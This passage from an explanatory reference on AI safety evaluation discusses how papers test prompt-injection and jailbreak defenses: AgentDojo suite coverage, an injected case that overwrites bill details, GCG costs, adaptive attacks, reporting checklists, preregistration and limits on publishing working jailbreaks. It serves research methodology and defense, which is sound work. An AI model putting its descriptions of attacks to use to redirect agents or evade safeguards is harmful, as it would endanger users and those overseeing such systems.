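*AutoDojo* (2026) leaves out workspace and explains that workspace's long documents kept agents from completing any tasks. In a preliminary run, agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of workspace cases. Because the paper states its reason, readers can judge it, and some may find it weak, since agents completed at least one task in the other 47%.

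Leaving out the workspace suite can hide most of a defense's benefit. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports results by suite for a defense that repeats the user's request after each tool call. With GPT-4o, the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 50% to 76% on workspace, but by less than eight percentage points on each of the other suites. Running a whole suite still does not guarantee a sound evaluation, because individual cases can be flawed. The same paper describes an AgentDojo case in which the attacker's text replaces the details of the bill the user wants to pay, so no agent could complete the task.

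*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) shows that a paper can use a benchmark in full. It runs 13 models on all four suites and reports the number of samples for each suite. Papers that share a benchmark must still choose which rival defenses to include. *PromptArmor* omits defenses that retrain the model, such as SecAlign, because they complete few AgentDojo tasks even without an attack. *AgentArmor* (2025) includes SecAlign among its seven rivals. A defense's low task completion seems a better reason to report its results than to omit them, because readers could then see the problem.

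Jailbreak researchers also mix parts of different benchmarks. Luo and Han used all 100 goals from JailbreakBench because a compact set suited the scale of their experiments, but they scored responses with HarmBench's judge, which had agreed most closely with human labels of the four they compared. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) combines 300 HarmBench requests with six attacks selected for the study. Both choices are reasonable, but neither paper's ASR is directly comparable with a score from the full original benchmark.

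### Four sets of reporting rules

Reporting rules let authors keep their own tests but make them disclose more about those tests. The longest checklist considered here, *reforms* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), comes from outside safety research. It has 32 questions for studies that use a machine learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, such as one about how predictable children's life outcomes are. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on the list.

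| Proposal | Main requirements | Who would enforce it | Trial so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Define what an ASR measures, compare like with like, check that the requests really are prohibited, report judge accuracy for each system and attack | Not specified | None reported |
| Li and colleagues | Eight items for agent benchmarks, including the threat model, over-refusal, severity of harm and variation between runs | Not specified | None reported |
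| Navaie | Eight principles, including preregistration, reporting of failures, and independent attempts to break major safety claims | Conferences, journals, funders and regulators | Scoring of eight existing papers |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 32 questions on goals, data, modeling, metrics and limits | Authors, referees and journals | None reported |

Li and colleagues' rules are for people who build benchmarks. Of the 45 benchmarks and related resources in their comparison, 26 omit at least one basic fact, such as the number of tasks. Li and colleagues also want the field to settle on 8 to 10 benchmarks that together cover every kind of risk. Many papers would then report results on some of the same benchmarks, but this wouldn't produce a single safety ranking.

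Besides the four requirements in the table, Chouldechova and colleagues want studies that compare attack success rates (ASRs) to include repeated plain requests as a baseline. They also found that papers often define ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their code. Without detailed logs, readers usually can't recompute the rate in a comparable way.

The *reforms* checklist would not apply to most papers that propose a defense. Kapoor and colleagues exclude research that develops machine learning methods, such as a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They add that parts of the checklist could still help. Its first question asks authors to state the population their claim covers, much as a threat model specifies the attacks a defense should withstand.

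Navaie's code comes closest to a rule for safety methods. Its requirements scale with the claim, so exploratory work needs little more than clear labels and a list of uncertainties. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures needs a red-team report and either an independent replication or an outside attempt to refute it.

To test the scoring system, Navaie applied it to eight influential alignment papers, scoring each paper 0, 1 or 2 on each principle. All eight scored zero on the principle that includes full reporting of failures. That principle also covers conflicts of interest and record-keeping, so the zeros don't prove that anyone hid bad results. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed with 83% of the ratings. Navaie also writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the paper's table gives averages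 of 0.75 to 1 in three of the four groups. The exercise shows that people can apply the rubric. Navaie doesn't claim it shows that the code improves research.

### Preregistration

Preregistration targets selective reporting more directly than most of these rules, because authors commit to their tests before they see any results. Navaie requires it for claims that steer research, and has registered a protocol for the larger study of alignment papers. The psychology results on Registered Reports are some evidence that preregistration works.

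A team could easily register the static part of a comparison grid, including its models, requests, judges, budgets and competing methods. It can't register an adaptive attack in the same detail, because the attacker has to react to the defense, but it could register who will attack, what access they will have, how long they may try and when they will stop. Registering these details would prevent the team from ending the search as soon as a weak attack fails. Registration wouldn't ensure that the attackers are skilled, and the team could still run the experiment privately before registering it.

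### An illustrative coverage requirement

None of the four proposals tells authors which cells of a comparison grid to fill. The following rule is only an illustration of how a conference might do so:

1. Before running the tests, authors derive the required attacks and models from their threat model and register the list.
2. They fill every required cell or explain the blank. Acceptable reasons might include missing code or an estimated cost beyond the budget, but not a poor result.
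3. They include the undefended model, a simple baseline and the strongest earlier defense, and they state how they identified the strongest.
4. They run an adaptive attack with a stated budget, against the rival defenses as well as their own.
5. They report over-refusal and usefulness for the same version of the system that faced the attacks.
6. They release results for each cell, with the individual responses and verdicts where this is safe.

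The imaginary team from the start of this reference built a filter for text and assumed that attackers know how it works. Its plan for one target model might look like this:

| | Plain requests, 50 tries | Shared static attacks | Adaptive attack | Harmless requests | Image attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | Run | Run | Run | Run | Outside the claim |
| Self-reminder prompt | Run | Run | Run | Run | Outside the claim |
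| Strongest earlier filter | Run | Run | Not run: code unavailable | Run from published outputs | Outside the claim |
| New filter | Run | Run | Run | Run | Outside the claim |

The third row shows why the explanations need checking. If the earlier filter's code is unavailable, the team should also explain how it ran the static attacks. A referee would know to ask this after seeing the plan, but not after seeing only a finished table with the column removed.

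The rule about rivals in item 4 is needed for a fair comparison, even though it may look excessive. If only the new filter faced a tailored attack, it would look worse than an older filter that faced old jailbreaks, which would penalize authors for testing their own work properly. An adaptive attack that does worse than the static ones, as happened with Progent, shouldn't count.

Which earlier defense counts as strongest depends on the measure. In the grid of 29 defenses, the one with the best average result was not the one with the best worst-case result. A team that makes a worst-case claim should compare its defense with the one that did best in the worst case, and including both would be safer.

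Some of this is already practical. The *SoK* on prompt security treats every result as a combination of a model, an attack, a defense, a set of requests and a judge. It comes with a public release of 166,200 outputs for harmful requests, along with the settings and verdicts. Testing every combination of its 11 models, 21 attack settings and 10 defense settings on 100 requests would have produced 231,000 outputs. The protocol runs only attacks that suit the access available for each model, which probably accounts for most of the missing 28%. Readers who distrust one of the judges can rescore the stored outputs without repeating the attacks.

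### Objection: authors will tune defenses to the test

Once everyone knows the required tests, designers can build defenses that pass those tests but few others. The gap between Qwen3Guard's results on public and new prompts may be an example. Attack designers can do the same, and Croce and colleagues warned that some attacks might already be overfitted to the two defended models that everyone used for testing.

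Benchmark maintainers can keep part of the test secret. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided between a public practice set and a private official one. MLCommons also withholds the exact attacks in its jailbreak benchmark. Secrecy makes it harder to tune models to the test, but it keeps most outsiders from checking whether the prompts are harmful or the attacks work properly. MLCommons partly addresses this problem by letting authorized auditors and trusted researchers examine the material.

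The adaptive-attack column protects better because its attacks change with each defense. For the same reason, nobody can fully standardize it, and two teams' adaptive results will never be as comparable as two AutoAttack scores. A conference can still standardize what authors disclose about the attacker's access, budget and stopping rule. RobustBench also partly addresses the problem with a column for the lowest accuracy found so far. A similar column for language-model defenses would let later attackers correct an early result if someone maintained it and people submitted attacks. RobustML's experience suggests that maintainers shouldn't rely on volunteers alone.

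### Objection: only large laboratories could afford it

GCG alone, at its default settings, would need about 205 million forward passes to cover a grid of four systems, two target models and 100 requests. A university group might reasonably decide to publish elsewhere, and the requirement would then favor companies.

The rule lets authors leave a cell blank when filling it would take a lot of work, provided they add a sentence saying so. They can also narrow the claim. A team that has tested only static attacks could write that its filter stops common old jailbreaks, and it would not need an adaptive column. Archived attack prompts further reduce the work of filling the static columns.

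Authors could also run a well-chosen subset of tests. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) presents a way to measure how well a smaller set of tasks preserves the overall ranking of models, with evidence from time series and language tasks. The method suits benchmarks with more than 50 tasks. Choosing tests this way is promising for average-case claims but risky for worst-case ones. An attack that defeats only one defense may barely affect the average ranking, so a method designed to preserve that ranking could easily leave the attack out.

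Navaie suggests that funders share the cost by reserving perhaps 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for teams that propose credible ways to refute prominent claims. Another advantage is that the people who attack a defense would not be the people who want it to succeed. Navaie also argues that a laboratory that adopts strict rules on its own falls behind competitors that don't, so conferences, funders or regulators would have to apply the rules to everyone.

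### Objection: some results are unsafe to publish

Publishing a working jailbreak for weapons questions could help someone do harm, and releasing every response would include the dangerous answers. But authors can nearly always publish the attack success rate, the budget and the number of requests without the attack itself. Maple, Yucel and colleagues publish their overall rates and methods but not their prompts or attack code.

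Navaie proposes four levels of release: fully public, public with sensitive parts removed, shared with vetted outsiders, and delayed. A committee with at least one reviewer from outside the study would have to record who could misuse the material, how much harm they could do, and when to reconsider the decision. Its members would sign a public notice of what they decided. The procedure is meant to stop "too dangerous to publish" from being used as an excuse that nobody can examine.

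Small teams may struggle to provide vetted access, though, because it takes work. Researchers also disagree about what should be made public. The *SoK* on prompt security released a collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts, while MLCommons keeps even its reusable templates private. Publishing old prompts that have already circulated probably adds less risk than publishing a new attack that still works on current products.

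### Objection: authors can comply without changing anything

A team could fill every cell with weak attacks, or give "too expensive" as the reason for every blank. Existing practice gives some reason to worry about this. Nine of the ten papers in Navaie's pilot discussed their limitations substantively, but in the separate scoring of eight papers, none earned a point for a structured account of its uncertainties. Authors may have learned to write a limitations section without doing the harder work of accounting for their uncertainties systematically.

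Kapoor and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite evidence that checklists have improved reporting in other fields, and they built on one that NeurIPS used for submissions in 2020. But that evidence is about how well authors describe their work, whereas a coverage requirement is meant to change which tests they run. Clear reporting still helps, because readers who can see that an attack was weak can discount the result.

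RobustBench had more direct control because its maintainers ran the test themselves. A conference can't do that for every paper, but it could check a random sample. Navaie suggests random audits of released material and a lottery that selects major claims for independent verification, so that authors can't predict which results will be checked. If a conference verified 10% of papers, a team that published ten would have about a 65% chance of being checked at least once. Authors would also publish digital fingerprints of their files, which would reveal any later changes.

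These measures would make empty compliance harder, but Navaie concedes that well-funded teams might still produce convincing paperwork. Nobody has yet run the trial Navaie proposes, in which a conference, funder or laboratory would adopt the code for one group of projects and compare the results with those of a control group under the existing rules.
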